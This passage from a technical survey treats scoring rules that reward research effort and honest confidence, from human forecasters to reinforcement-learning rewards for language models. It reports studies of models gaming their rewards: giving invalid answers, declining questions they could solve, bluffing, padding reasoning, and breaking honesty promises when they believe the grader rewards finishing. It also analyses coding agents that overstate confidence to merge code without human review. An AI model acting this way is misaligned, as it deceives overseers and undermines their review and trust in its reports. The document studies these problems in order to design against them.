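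As with the student's test questions, the markup pays for lucky guesses, and it grows as the research gets weaker. In the patch example, a check that costs 0.10 and moves belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2 requires an average payment of at least 0.27. For a check with the same cost that moves belief only to 0.55 or 0.45, the minimum rises to 1.10. The markup is needed because the forecaster can never be charged. A designer who could charge an entry fee equal to the value of guessing would pay 0.10 on average in both cases.

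Some researchers look for the cheapest contract that gets the research done under this requirement. Papireddygari and Waggoner's *Contracts with Information Acquisition, via Scoring Rules* (2022) adds a second hidden choice, an action that the forecaster takes after the research and that affects the outcome. For example, an analyst might study a project and then run it, while the designer sees only how the project turns out. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), as Liu and Saona summarise them, let the forecaster choose any kind of research, at a cost that depends on the choice. If the forecaster dislikes risk, the designer does worse than if it could observe the research directly, because the payments that motivate learning also expose the forecaster to risk.

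### Research that unfolds over time

Someone flipping a coin gets results steadily, but an auditor may search for weeks and find nothing. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (Li and Libgober, 2023) studies a forecaster looking for one piece of evidence, such as a red flag in a company's accounts. In each period the forecaster can look, at cost c. Once it finds the evidence it has nothing more to learn, but finding nothing may also shift its belief. The designer of the scoring rule can't see the effort or the findings, must keep rewards between 0 and 1, and wants the forecaster to keep looking for as long as possible.

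For a single piece of research, the V-shaped rule works best with its kink at the forecaster's current belief, but when research is done in steps, the belief changes as the work proceeds. Suppose a reviewer thinks a program has a bug with probability 0.8. Each hour of testing costs 0.02 and exposes the bug, if there is one, with probability 0.2. A rule with its kink at 0.8 pays 1 for correctly reporting no bug and 0.25 for correctly reporting a bug. The reviewer gives up after 9 hours without a finding, because its belief has fallen to 0.35 and a reward of 0.25 is too small to justify further search. If the designer instead pays 1 for either correct verdict, which puts the kink at 0.5, the reviewer continues for up to 17 hours. The first hour of work is less attractive under this rule, since the reviewer could report a bug at once and expect 0.8, but starting is still worthwhile.

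In this example the designer needs only one report, at the end. Li and Libgober prove that a single final report can motivate as much effort as any scheme in three kinds of research: when a lack of findings carries no information, when every finding settles the question, and when only one kind of finding is possible. With one kind of finding, the best rule may need a middle option that pays something even for a wrong answer. This option makes early work more attractive because the forecaster may end up with an intermediate belief.

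Rewards may have to depend on when reports are made if findings can point either way without settling the question. In a ten-period example from Li and Libgober, the forecaster starts with a belief of 2/3 that an event will happen. In each period, encouraging evidence turns up with probability 1/3 if the event will happen and 1/10 if it won't. Discouraging evidence turns up with probability 1/10 if the event will happen and 1/5 if it won't. Ten periods without any evidence lower the belief to about 0.19. If rewards can depend on timing, the designer can get the forecaster to work all ten periods when work costs up to 0.049 per period. If rewards depend only on a single final report, the limit is about 0.041.

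The better scheme starts with a high reward for a correct discouraging report and lowers it over time. The high early reward gives the forecaster a reason to start, and the later cuts make stopping less attractive. This doesn't work with a single final report, because a forecaster with a late finding would claim the early reward. Raising the reward over time would backfire, because the forecaster could do nothing and wait for the increase. Timing makes no difference over two periods. Li and Libgober prove that it can matter if the horizon is long enough, the evidence is noisy and the belief drifts slowly.

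### When the designer doesn't know the cost

All of these calculations use the cost of research, which the forecaster often knows but the designer doesn't. The designer can respond by offering a menu of scoring rules and letting the forecaster choose one before starting the research. A single scoring rule is already a menu of bets, but the forecaster chooses among those after the research. Zermeño's 2011 work on menus belongs to this literature.

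The coin formula shows what a menu can do. Take p = 0.5 and two forecasters, one who pays 0.0001 per flip and one who pays 0.0004. Under the ordinary Brier score they flip 50 and 25 times. Now the designer also offers a second rule, with four times the penalty for error and a fixed payment of 1.765 instead of 1. Their expected payoffs after the cost of flipping are these:

| Cost per flip | Ordinary Brier score | Second rule | Flips under the rule chosen |
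|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.740 | 0.745 | 100 |
| 0.0004 | 0.730 | 0.725 | 25 |

The forecaster with cheap flips chooses the higher stakes and the other doesn't, so the extra research is done by the one who can do it cheaply. If the designer offered only the higher stakes, both would flip more, including the one whose flips are expensive. But a forecaster who is confident and wrong under the second rule can lose more than 2, so the menu works only for people who can afford to lose money.

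A designer who deals with the same forecaster repeatedly can learn its costs from how it responds. In *Learning to Incentivize Information Acquisition* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the designer announces a scoring rule in each round and the forecaster picks one of K effort levels. The designer sees the choice but doesn't know at first what each level costs the forecaster or how informative it is. The designer gradually learns how informative each level is from the forecaster's honest reports. To learn about costs, the designer looks for the rule at which the forecaster switches from one level to another. At that point, the difference in expected payment between the two levels equals the difference in their costs.

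In the patch example, suppose the designer pays w for a correct verdict. The forecaster runs the check when 0.3w is at least the cost of the check. If the forecaster starts checking when w reaches 1/3, the check costs 0.10. The designer can find this switching point to within a thousandth in ten rounds by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 1.

The full algorithm of Chen and colleagues uses these estimates to choose the rule that looks most profitable, adjusting them optimistically for effort levels it has observed less often. It mixes in a little of a rule already known to produce the intended effort level, in case the estimates are slightly off. The designer's total shortfall against the best rule over T rounds grows in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, so running eight times as many rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round.

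The designer needs a starting list with at least one rule that produces each effort level. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a list no algorithm can guarantee that the average shortfall shrinks, because the rules that produce the best level may be too rare for the designer to find. If extra effort has diminishing returns, the designer can build the list by paying the forecaster a share of the designer's benefit and varying that share.

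*Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* (ICML 2025) keeps this set-up, but its designer wants to end up with a rule within ε of the best, with high probability, and doesn't mind losses along the way. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, the number of rounds needed grows as C³K⁶/ε³, where C is the number of things the forecaster might observe and K is the number of effort levels. The newer bound grows as MK/ε², where M is the number of different beliefs the forecaster might reach and is at most KC. Halving ε therefore multiplies the newer bound by four instead of eight, and doubling the number of effort levels multiplies it by at most four instead of 64. A second version of the bound is smaller when some effort levels are clearly worse than the best, because the algorithm can rule them out quickly. The bounds leave out constants and logarithms, and both get worse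 if the starting rules only barely produce the intended effort levels.

### A metered reasoning budget

Both papers assume that the designer can see the effort level, which is often difficult with human experts. The ICML paper suggests making a market researcher host surveys on the client's website, or sending the client's own staff along on street interviews. The assumption fits language models much better, because the developer can set several reasoning budgets, count the tokens and record the tool calls. If the only cost to the model is a charge that the developer sets, the developer also knows that cost and doesn't need to search for it. The developer still has to learn how much each budget improves the model's answers, and can measure this on questions with known outcomes.

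A developer who can fully observe effort can require a set amount of it, without using a scoring rule to motivate it. The rule is still needed to encourage honest reporting and any effort that the measurement misses. A thousand tokens might contain a careful check or just padding, so a token count leaves some effort hidden. Chen and colleagues say that learning the best rule without observing the forecaster's choice remains hard in general.

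The coin model suits an AI system that runs independent tests or draws several answers to the same question. But repeated answers from one system are likely to share some errors, which more samples won't remove. If the shared error adds a fixed amount to the expected loss, the best number of samples doesn't change, but the final report is less accurate than the formula implies. A system that can choose when to stop is closer to Li and Libgober's forecaster. If its log accurately records the work, the log may also show when the system found something, which would make it harder to pass off a late finding as an early one.

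The methods for learning costs fit AI models less well. They assume a forecaster that has fixed abilities and responds to each new rule by maximizing its payment that round. A model in training adjusts gradually, and its abilities change along the way. After training, a model may not respond to a new rule unless the rule appears in its instructions. The markup for lucky guesses, by contrast, is mainly a problem with people, because a developer can give a model negative rewards but can't easily charge an annotator for a wrong answer.

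## Rewarding a model in training for working harder on an answer

Reinforcement learning already uses a scoring rule, usually a very simple one. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program compares the answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then makes responses with higher rewards more likely. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its average reward is p, so work that raises p by 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.1.

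Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't affect whether it rains, a model chooses the answer whose correctness determines its score. The reward therefore has to encourage both better answers and accurate estimates of how good those answers are, and these two incentives conflict.

### What a better answer earns

A reward based only on correctness gives a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the model states a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model honestly states q = p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p².

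The Brier term would not work alone, because its expected value, −p(1 − p), is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1. A deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would therefore earn the maximum. Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus for correctness fixes this for the Brier score, but that no finite bonus does so for the log score. Under the log score, with natural logarithms and a bonus of 1, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberately wrong answer only if its chance of success is above about 0.65. They tested this on a toy task in which a model saw up to five draws from five options and predicted the next draw. The model trained with the log score learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, and its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% for the model trained with the Brier score.

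Another approach lets the model decline to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering scores (p − t)/(1 − t) on average. A model that declines whenever this is negative therefore has an expected score of max(0, (p − t)/(1 − t)). Kalai and colleagues designed the rule for benchmarks, where under right-or-wrong scoring "I don't know" never scores higher than a guess. Giving the model a search tool doesn't change that, since a guess can still earn a point when the search fails. Others use the same scoring rule in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond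 to thresholds of 0.5 and about 0.99.

The rewards pay different amounts for the same improvement:

| Chance of a correct answer | Right-or-wrong | Correctness plus Brier | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| From 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The rules in the last three columns favour questions the model can already mostly answer. They also use a wider range of rewards: with a threshold of 0.75, rewards run from −3 to 1, four times the range of the right-or-wrong reward. If every rule has to fit within a range of 1, none rewards raising p more than the right-or-wrong reward does, because the slope of the value function is the reward for a correct answer minus the reward for a wrong one, and the right-or-wrong reward already makes that difference as large as the range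 allows.

### What checking an answer earns

The other rewards do better when extra work helps the model judge its answer but not improve it. In the patch example, a check moves the chance of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. If the model has no other patch to offer, the check adds nothing to its expected right-or-wrong reward, because the model submits the same answer whatever the result. The check adds 0.09 under correctness plus Brier. It adds 0.30 under the threshold reward with t = 0.5, because the model can decline when the check goes badly. When both rewards are rescaled to a range of 1, these gains are still 0.045 and 0.15.

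Before rescaling, these gains match those of the Brier score and the V-shaped rule. The threshold reward is a V-shaped rule with a flat left arm, so it also gives the largest gain when its kink is at the model's current chance of success. In the example, moving t to 0.25 cuts the gain to 0.03, and moving it to 0.75 cuts the gain to 0.10. A flat arm has one advantage over a rising one, because a model that is very likely to fail gets no extra reward for making failure more certain.

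Because the reward is flat below t, a model far below t has no incentive to improve gradually. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.7 on a hard problem adds no reward if t is 0.75. In theory, t should be at or slightly below the model's current success rate and rise as the model improves. But success rates differ between questions, so a single threshold can be close to only some of them.

One way around this is to use many thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reward of Damani and colleagues combines the rewards for every threshold. If each threshold's reward is scaled to 1 − t for a correct answer and −t for a mistake, an attempt is worth p − t. Integrating max(0, p − t) over t from 0 to 1 gives p²/2, which is half the expected value of the correctness-plus-Brier reward. The Brier-based reward therefore gives some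 incentive to check an answer at any level of confidence, but less than a well-placed threshold would.

*TIAR* (2026) instead bases the reward for declining on the model's success rate on each question. Declining earns 1 if all the model's attempts at a question fail, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. This creates a new problem, because a model that maximises its score can now earn as much by always failing and declining as by always being right.

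### When to stop working

Now let each token cost c. A model should continue as long as the next stretch of reasoning adds more to its expected reward than it costs. If p(n) is the chance of a correct answer after n tokens and V is the value function, the stopping point satisfies

V′(p) × p′(n) = c.

V′ is 1 for the right-or-wrong reward and 2p for correctness plus Brier. For the threshold reward, it is 1/(1 − t) above the threshold and 0 below it.

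As an illustration, take a question on which the model starts with a 0.2 chance of success and can reach at most 0.9, and let every 1,000 tokens halve the remaining gap. The chance then rises to 0.55, 0.725, 0.81, 0.86 and so on. If the model can stop after any multiple of 1,000 tokens, the best amounts of reasoning are these:

| Price per 1,000 tokens | Right-or-wrong | Correctness plus Brier | Threshold 0.75 |
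|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.10 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.11 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

The threshold reward draws the most work from the model until the token penalty reaches about 0.106, at which point the model abruptly stops working at all. The first 2,000 tokens earn nothing under this rule, so the reward for later tokens has to outweigh the penalty for all of them. A model that looked only 1,000 tokens ahead would give up however small the penalty was.

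*OS-Pruner* (2026) treats reasoning as this kind of stopping problem, comparing the value of answering now with the value of taking another step and then acting optimally. It proves that stopping at a fixed level of confidence can do arbitrarily worse. For example, a model that is 60% confident should continue if the next step will probably settle the question, and stop if more reasoning won't help.

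When returns halve like this, halving the penalty per token adds a fixed amount of reasoning. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a language model, uses a similar relation to let users choose an effort level. The penalty per token falls exponentially as the level rises, so the preferred length rises linearly in a simple mathematical model. Once the total penalty reaches a cap, extra tokens add nothing to it.

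A developer can also discourage long reasoning without penalizing each token. In *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), the model solves several problems in order within one token budget and gets no reward for unfinished problems. Longer reasoning therefore reduces the reward only if it leaves too few tokens to answer another problem, whereas a per-token penalty applies even to tokens that would otherwise have gone unused.

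Choosing the size of a length penalty is difficult in practice. *e1* (2025) found that results were highly sensitive to it. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) points out that a fixed penalty stops the reasoning before accuracy has levelled off, and proposes rewarding length early in training and penalizing it later. Stopping before accuracy levels off can be reasonable if tokens are expensive. The better reason for the schedule is that a model has to learn how to use long reasoning, and an early penalty may discourage long reasoning before the model has learned to use it well.

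Some scoring rules reward effort directly. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) penalises wrong answers shorter than a target length and leaves correct answers alone. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds or subtracts a length term depending on whether longer or shorter reasoning works better on the question. As written, its formula gives a wrong answer of maximum length the same reward as a correct answer of almost no length when the question favours long reasoning. Because both rules use length to measure effort, a model can satisfy them as well by padding as by thinking.

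For search agents, effort is measured in tool calls. *ESearch-R1* (2025) trains an agent to look for objects in a building, with a larger penalty for moving than for asking a person and a very small one for consulting its own memory. The penalty rises with each further question. *SAAS* (2026) argues that penalising every search equally discourages searches that a question needs. It penalises searching only when the model could have answered without it, or when the model searches more than it did in its shortest successful attempt. *LexiHorizon* (2026) gives a bonus for searching, but only if the answer receives credit. Each call adds 0.5% to the accuracy reward, up to 30 calls. A model can't earn the bonus by making useless calls and then answering wrongly, but calls made after it has found the answer still increase its reward.

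### What the experiments measured

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which asks models to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. Adding the Brier term to the right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, from 0.37 to 0.03. Accuracy was almost the same, at 63.0% without the term and 62.1% with it. On mathematics, the term lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy was 72.9% without it and 72.7% with it.

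The model with the Brier term also wrote much more on HotpotQA, averaging 249 tokens against the other model's 92. Most of the difference came from the instructions, which asked the Brier model to analyse its own uncertainty. The other model wrote 224 tokens when given the same request. When neither analysed its uncertainty, the Brier model averaged 113 tokens and the other 92, so the reward changed what the model reported far more than how much it worked.

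He and colleagues trained models of 4 billion and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics and HotpotQA questions, stating a different threshold in each prompt. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from about 19% to about 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. When the models had to answer every question, the choice of reward barely affected accuracy. The larger model scored 64.0% after right-or-wrong training, 64.2% with the Brier term and 64.1% with thresholds. Raising the token limit from about 4,000 to 16,000 made more difference where long reasoning helps. Accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics contest, rose from 27% to 39%, while most other results changed much less.

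*StartLux-Decision* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on penalizing long reasoning. It combines a proper score with a penalty for reasoning beyond a soft limit. Before this training, a 4-billion-parameter model used about 2,100 tokens per problem and scored 60.4% on a benchmark of demanding decisions. Training with a soft limit of 512 tokens roughly halved the reasoning and lowered the score to 52.9%, though calibration improved. Training without the penalty gave a score of 61.7%, but the reasoning was 40% longer, and about a third of responses hit the hard limit of 4,096 tokens before finishing. A well-calibrated model may therefore have stopped working through hard problems and be accurately reporting that it doesn't know the answers.

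Forecasting models face the original problem, because they can't influence the events they predict. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved yes-or-no questions, with the negative Brier score as its reward. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. The training used two penalties for a missing forecast. The strict one was 1, the largest possible Brier loss. The soft one was 0.25, so giving no forecast lost exactly as much as forecasting 0.5, which favors neither outcome.

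The difficulty with self-chosen answers also arises with free-form questions about the future, such as who will win an election. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 50,000 such questions. When trained with a Brier reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples, with almost no confidence. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced this to about 4% and improved accuracy. The paper attributes the "Unknown" answers to the small reward for a correct guess made with low confidence. A reward like p² has the same weakness, because its slope is close to zero when p is small.

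*FutureWorld* (2026) comes closer to rewarding research. Its agent searches for evidence on open questions, makes forecasts, and receives the negative Brier score as its reward once the outcomes are known. Training treats each search query as one of the agent's actions, so a good forecast also reinforces the searches that led to it. Predictions on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight days of training.

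None of these experiments isolates effort. A better score after training could come from more work on each question, more skilful work or better reporting. To separate these causes, a developer would have to keep the model, the prompts and the token price fixed, change only how much the reward rises for a given improvement in p, and measure the amount of useful reasoning, not just the number of tokens.

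### Whether training produces a score maximiser

The calculations so far assume that the model finds the behaviour that maximises its reward, but training can only reinforce behaviour that the model has tried. Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When every response in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. If a model runs a certain check in 1% of its responses, only about 8% of groups of eight will include the check. Training can't reinforce it in the other groups, however much it would have raised the reward.

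GRPO also usually divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can cancel the designer's choice of how heavily to penalize wrong answers. Suppose four of eight responses decline and four are wrong. Relative to the group's average, the wrong answers score −4.5 under a threshold of 0.9 and about −0.06 under a threshold of 0.1. After the division, they score −1 in both cases. He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two different rewards, and that models trained with the division behaved almost identically at every threshold. They therefore leave the division out, as do Damani and colleagues. Likewise, if all eight answers are correct and differ only in length, the division makes a tiny penalty per token produce the same update as a large one.

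Even without the division, the size of the rewards affects training in ways the theory doesn't account for. Multiplying all the rewards at one threshold by a constant doesn't change which response is best, but when He and colleagues scaled the rewards to 1 − t and −t from the start, the model failed to learn the differences between thresholds. With the original penalties, which grow without limit as t approaches 1, it learned the differences early, but its behaviour fluctuated sharply. They got the best balance by starting with the large penalties and gradually moving to the scaled ones.

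If the threshold t is set too high, training can teach a model to decline even questions it would probably get right. Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance on half its questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest, and t is 0.75. The best policy answers only the easy half and earns an average of 0.30 per question. Answering everything loses 0.60 per question, and declining everything earns 0. If training first shifts the model's willingness to answer on all questions together, it will push the model towards declining everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, prove that this can happen when average success is below t and the questions share a limited internal measure of confidence. The average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering, so a developer watching the reward curve would see it improve. In their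 test, it took at most ten training steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop answering questions it could still solve. They recommend making the model always answer and state a confidence, rewarding it for correctness plus a proper score on that confidence, and applying the threshold only after training.

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied what happens near the threshold. One of their models got 70% of its school mathematics problems right when it answered. With a penalty equivalent to a threshold of about 0.75, slightly above its success rate, the model kept answering. At about 0.90, it collapsed into saying "I don't know".

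The main experiments separate the reward for improving from the reward for a lucky attempt. The model has to decide whether a conclusion follows from a set of facts and rules. It earns a fixed reward b, without any check, for claiming that the conclusion follows. It earns r for claiming that the conclusion doesn't follow, but only if it provides a valid certificate, which lists everything that can be derived. If a certificate is valid with probability p, attempting one earns pr on average, so a score maximiser with fixed abilities would bluff by claiming that the conclusion follows whenever b is larger than pr. In some runs, a checker examines each certificate. In others, a lottery awards r with a probability fixed at the model's initial success rate. The average reward is the same under both at the start, but it rises as the certificates improve only when the checker is used.

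With b slightly larger than pr, all four models under the checker at first drifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. Their rate of valid certificates had risen from 77% to about 86%, enough for honesty to earn more than bluffing. All the models under the lottery collapsed. Across nine matched pairs of runs in which bluffing initially earned more, five models under the checker stayed honest or recovered, and none under the lottery did. If bluffing replaces attempts too early, there are no attempts left to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest setting a generous reward for valid certificates at first and cutting it once the success rate has risen. The equivalent for a threshold would be to start it well below the model's success rate and raise it later. Their result shows that a reward for improvement can build skill during training, but not that the model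 works longer on any one question.

A model can also earn high rewards without any concept of reward, because training has reinforced useful habits. Such a model wouldn't change how hard it works when the developer announces a different reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether models act on what they believe the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that described opposite grader preferences, then compared their behaviour. In one task, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish its work. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. Both versions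 came from a training run without safety training.

Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating version's by 86. So the assumption that a model maximises its score seems to fit some models better after more reinforcement learning. But these tests concerned promises and coding style, and a model that follows the grader on those might not calculate how many more tokens are worth using. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. A model that does pursue the score would respond to a well-designed penalty on effort, but it would also have reason to pad its reasoning wherever the grader rewards length.

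## When the report also decides what the model may do

A coding agent finishes a patch and reports 92% confidence that it works. If the number is high enough, the developer lets the agent merge the patch without human review. The report therefore affects both the agent's accuracy score and whether it can merge without review. If the agent benefits from approval, perhaps because only merged patches earn it a task reward, it may overstate its confidence even though the scoring rule is proper.

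### The price of pretending

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) formalizes this conflict. A model knows the probability p that its action will succeed and reports r. It receives a strictly proper score for the report and a fixed prize if it wins approval. Only the ratio of the prize to the weight on accuracy matters, so the examples below measure the prize in units of the score. Under the Brier score, reporting r instead of p lowers the model's expected score by (r − p)². The model exaggerates whenever it can win approval with a false report that lowers its expected score by less than the prize.

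The designer wants to approve an action only if its chance of success is above some break-even probability. If merging a good patch without review gains the designer 1 and merging a bad one loses 4, the break-even probability is 0.8. Suppose the model's prize for approval is 0.01. If the designer approves every report of 0.8 or more, a model that believes the chance is 0.75 will report 0.8, because the lie lowers its expected score by only 0.0025. Any model with a belief between 0.7 and 0.8 will do the same, although a patch with a 0.7 chance of working loses the designer 0.5 on average.

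The designer can correct for this by raising the bar to the report at which a break-even model would lose exactly as much from lying as it would gain from approval. Here (r − 0.8)² = 0.01, so the bar moves to 0.9.

| Model's belief | Bar at 0.8 | Bar at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | Reports 0.65, no approval | Reports 0.65, no approval |
| 0.75 | Reports 0.80, approval | Reports 0.75, no approval |
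| 0.85 | Reports 0.85, approval | Reports 0.90, approval |
| 0.95 | Reports 0.95, approval | Reports 0.95, approval |

With the higher bar, models with beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9 still exaggerate, but models below 0.8 no longer gain by doing so. The designer therefore approves exactly the actions it would if it could see the models' beliefs. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a bar set this way sorts models perfectly under any strictly proper score, as long as the prize is no larger than the expected score a break-even model would lose by claiming certainty. The designer doesn't need to know how common good and bad patches are.

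No approval rule can sort the models this well and also keep their reports honest. Suppose the designer approves each action with a probability equal to the report. Models then overstate their beliefs by 0.005, which the designer could subtract, but a patch with a 50% chance of working is still approved half the time. A straight-line rule that never approves a model below 0.8 can never approve any model, because it has to be zero everywhere. The best rule must therefore bend or jump, which gives some models a reason to exaggerate. Lovén and Tarkoma emphasise that the designer causes this misreporting by choosing the rule that best serves the designer.

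The rule doesn't need a sudden jump, though. In the example, the chance of approval can rise steadily from 0 at a report of 0.85 to 1 at a report of 0.9, with the same result. If it rises more gently, some models with beliefs just above 0.8 do better by reporting below the bar, so the designer rejects some good actions.

If the prize is above 0.04, some models with confidence below 0.8 will claim certainty, because the prize exceeds the score they expect to lose by doing so. The designer can restore the 0.8 cut-off by approving only a fraction of the models that claim certainty. With a prize of 0.08, that fraction is half, so the designer gives up half the good actions. The log score avoids this problem because a model that claims certainty without having it faces an infinite expected loss, but that requires unlimited penalties.

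### What the raised bar costs

The reports no longer match actual success rates. If beliefs are spread evenly, patches with a report of exactly 0.9 work only about 85% of the time. This does no harm if the designer uses the number only to decide on approval, but it matters if someone else relies on it, as when a clinician reads a triage score.

The designer also has to know the prize. If approval is worth 0.0225 to the model, a bar of 0.9 lets through every model above 0.75. The prize depends on what training has made the model value, so the developer may have to estimate it. Exaggeration is slow to detect from outcomes, because the number of cases needed grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting an exaggeration of 0.01 takes about a hundred times as many cases as detecting one of 0.1. A developer who controls the training reward can more simply put more weight on accuracy. Quadrupling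 that weight cuts a relative prize of 0.01 to 0.0025 and lowers the bar from 0.9 to 0.85.

The problem can arise even if the model doesn't calculate any of this. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that under the Brier score, for a class of bell-shaped distributions of reports, policy-gradient training (the family of methods that includes GRPO) moves a model away from honest reporting even if it starts there. They also tested 540 configurations using best-of-N selection, which samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The results supported all five of their hypotheses and held up on two more families of open models. Best-of-N can only choose among reports a model already produces, so the experiment is evidence about which reports score highest under the combined reward, not about what a model learns over a long training run.

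A model that chooses its own action can also get approval honestly by attempting something easier and less useful. Lovén and colleagues prove that when a model can't do some tasks reliably, it can't be as helpful as possible, perfectly calibrated and fully autonomous at once. They suggest binding the model to a reporting policy in advance, or separating the roles of judging an action and taking it. Both keep the model helpful and calibrated but reduce its autonomy somewhat.

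### Rewarding effort makes exaggeration cheaper

The raised bar works because the Brier score penalizes exaggeration. The V-shaped rule, which Li and colleagues describe as a simple binary bet, does not penalize exaggeration that stays on one side of the kink. With a prior of 0.5 and a prize of 0.01, every model with a belief above 0.495 would therefore report certainty, and no bar could separate them.

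A designer who wants both effort and a usable bar can mix the two rules. Let the V-shaped rule have weight a and the Brier score weight 1 − a. In the patch example, the research gain from the check is

0.30a + 0.09(1 − a).

Only the Brier part charges for exaggeration, so a break-even model pays (1 − a)(r − 0.8)² to report r, and the bar has to be at

0.8 + √(0.01/(1 − a)).

| Weight on the V-shaped rule | Research gain | Bar |
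|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | None |

At a weight of 0.75, the bar reaches 1. Above that weight, the designer can't sort the models perfectly without rejecting some good actions. At a weight of 0.9, approving every claim of certainty lets through all models above about 0.68. The designer can restore the cut-off to 0.8 by approving only 40% of those claims.

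The trade-off exists because both incentives have to fit within the same range of payments. It is small at first, since giving half the weight to the V-shaped rule raises the bar only from 0.90 to 0.94. Lovén and Tarkoma take the score as given and design only the approval rule. They point out that flattening the score, which is best when the designer can choose only the score, would remove the penalty for pretending, which their bar relies on.

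A designer who can rewrite the score can improve on this mixture by penalizing exaggeration only where it matters. Suppose a correct verdict scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.05, but a model that asks for approval scores 0 if its patch fails. Asking for approval then gains the prize of 0.01 but risks losing 0.05, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 0.2. The cut-off is therefore still 0.8, every score stays between 0 and 1, and the check gains 0.285. But this rule is more sensitive to errors in the designer's estimate of the prize. If the prize is really 0.02, every model more than 0.6 confident in its patch asks for approval, whereas the pure Brier score with a bar of 0.9 would admit only models above about 0.76.

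### Cancelling the forecaster's stake

The conflict predates AI oversight. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and so has a reason to predict rain.

Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The forecaster's total gain is then just the score, and Boutilier proves that every payment rule that keeps such a forecaster honest has this form. In the patch example, the designer would deduct 0.01 each time it approves an action. The model would report its true belief, and the designer could move the bar back to 0.8.

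A forecaster facing such deductions may prefer not to take part. If it suspects that the mayor would hire the hall anyway, it does better to say nothing than to accept a deduction. To ensure that the forecaster takes part whatever it expects, the designer may have to pay it as much as the largest difference the decision could make to it. Boutilier therefore recommends using experts who have little stake in the decision or whose interests are already close to the designer's.

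The designer must also know the forecaster's stake, though a rough estimate still limits how far off the report can be. If the designer knows the stake in the patch example to within 0.0025 and uses a consistent estimate, the model can gain at most 0.0025 by lying. Since the Brier score penalizes the squared gap between the model's report and its belief, the report can be off by at most 0.05.

Unlike the raised bar, the deduction makes reports honest, but it doesn't improve the designer's decisions, because the raised bar already sorts the models perfectly. The deduction is therefore useful mainly when someone else will use the reports. Lovén and Tarkoma add that it can't be applied to a model with no budget, whose reward was fixed earlier in training.

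### When only the chosen action gets tested

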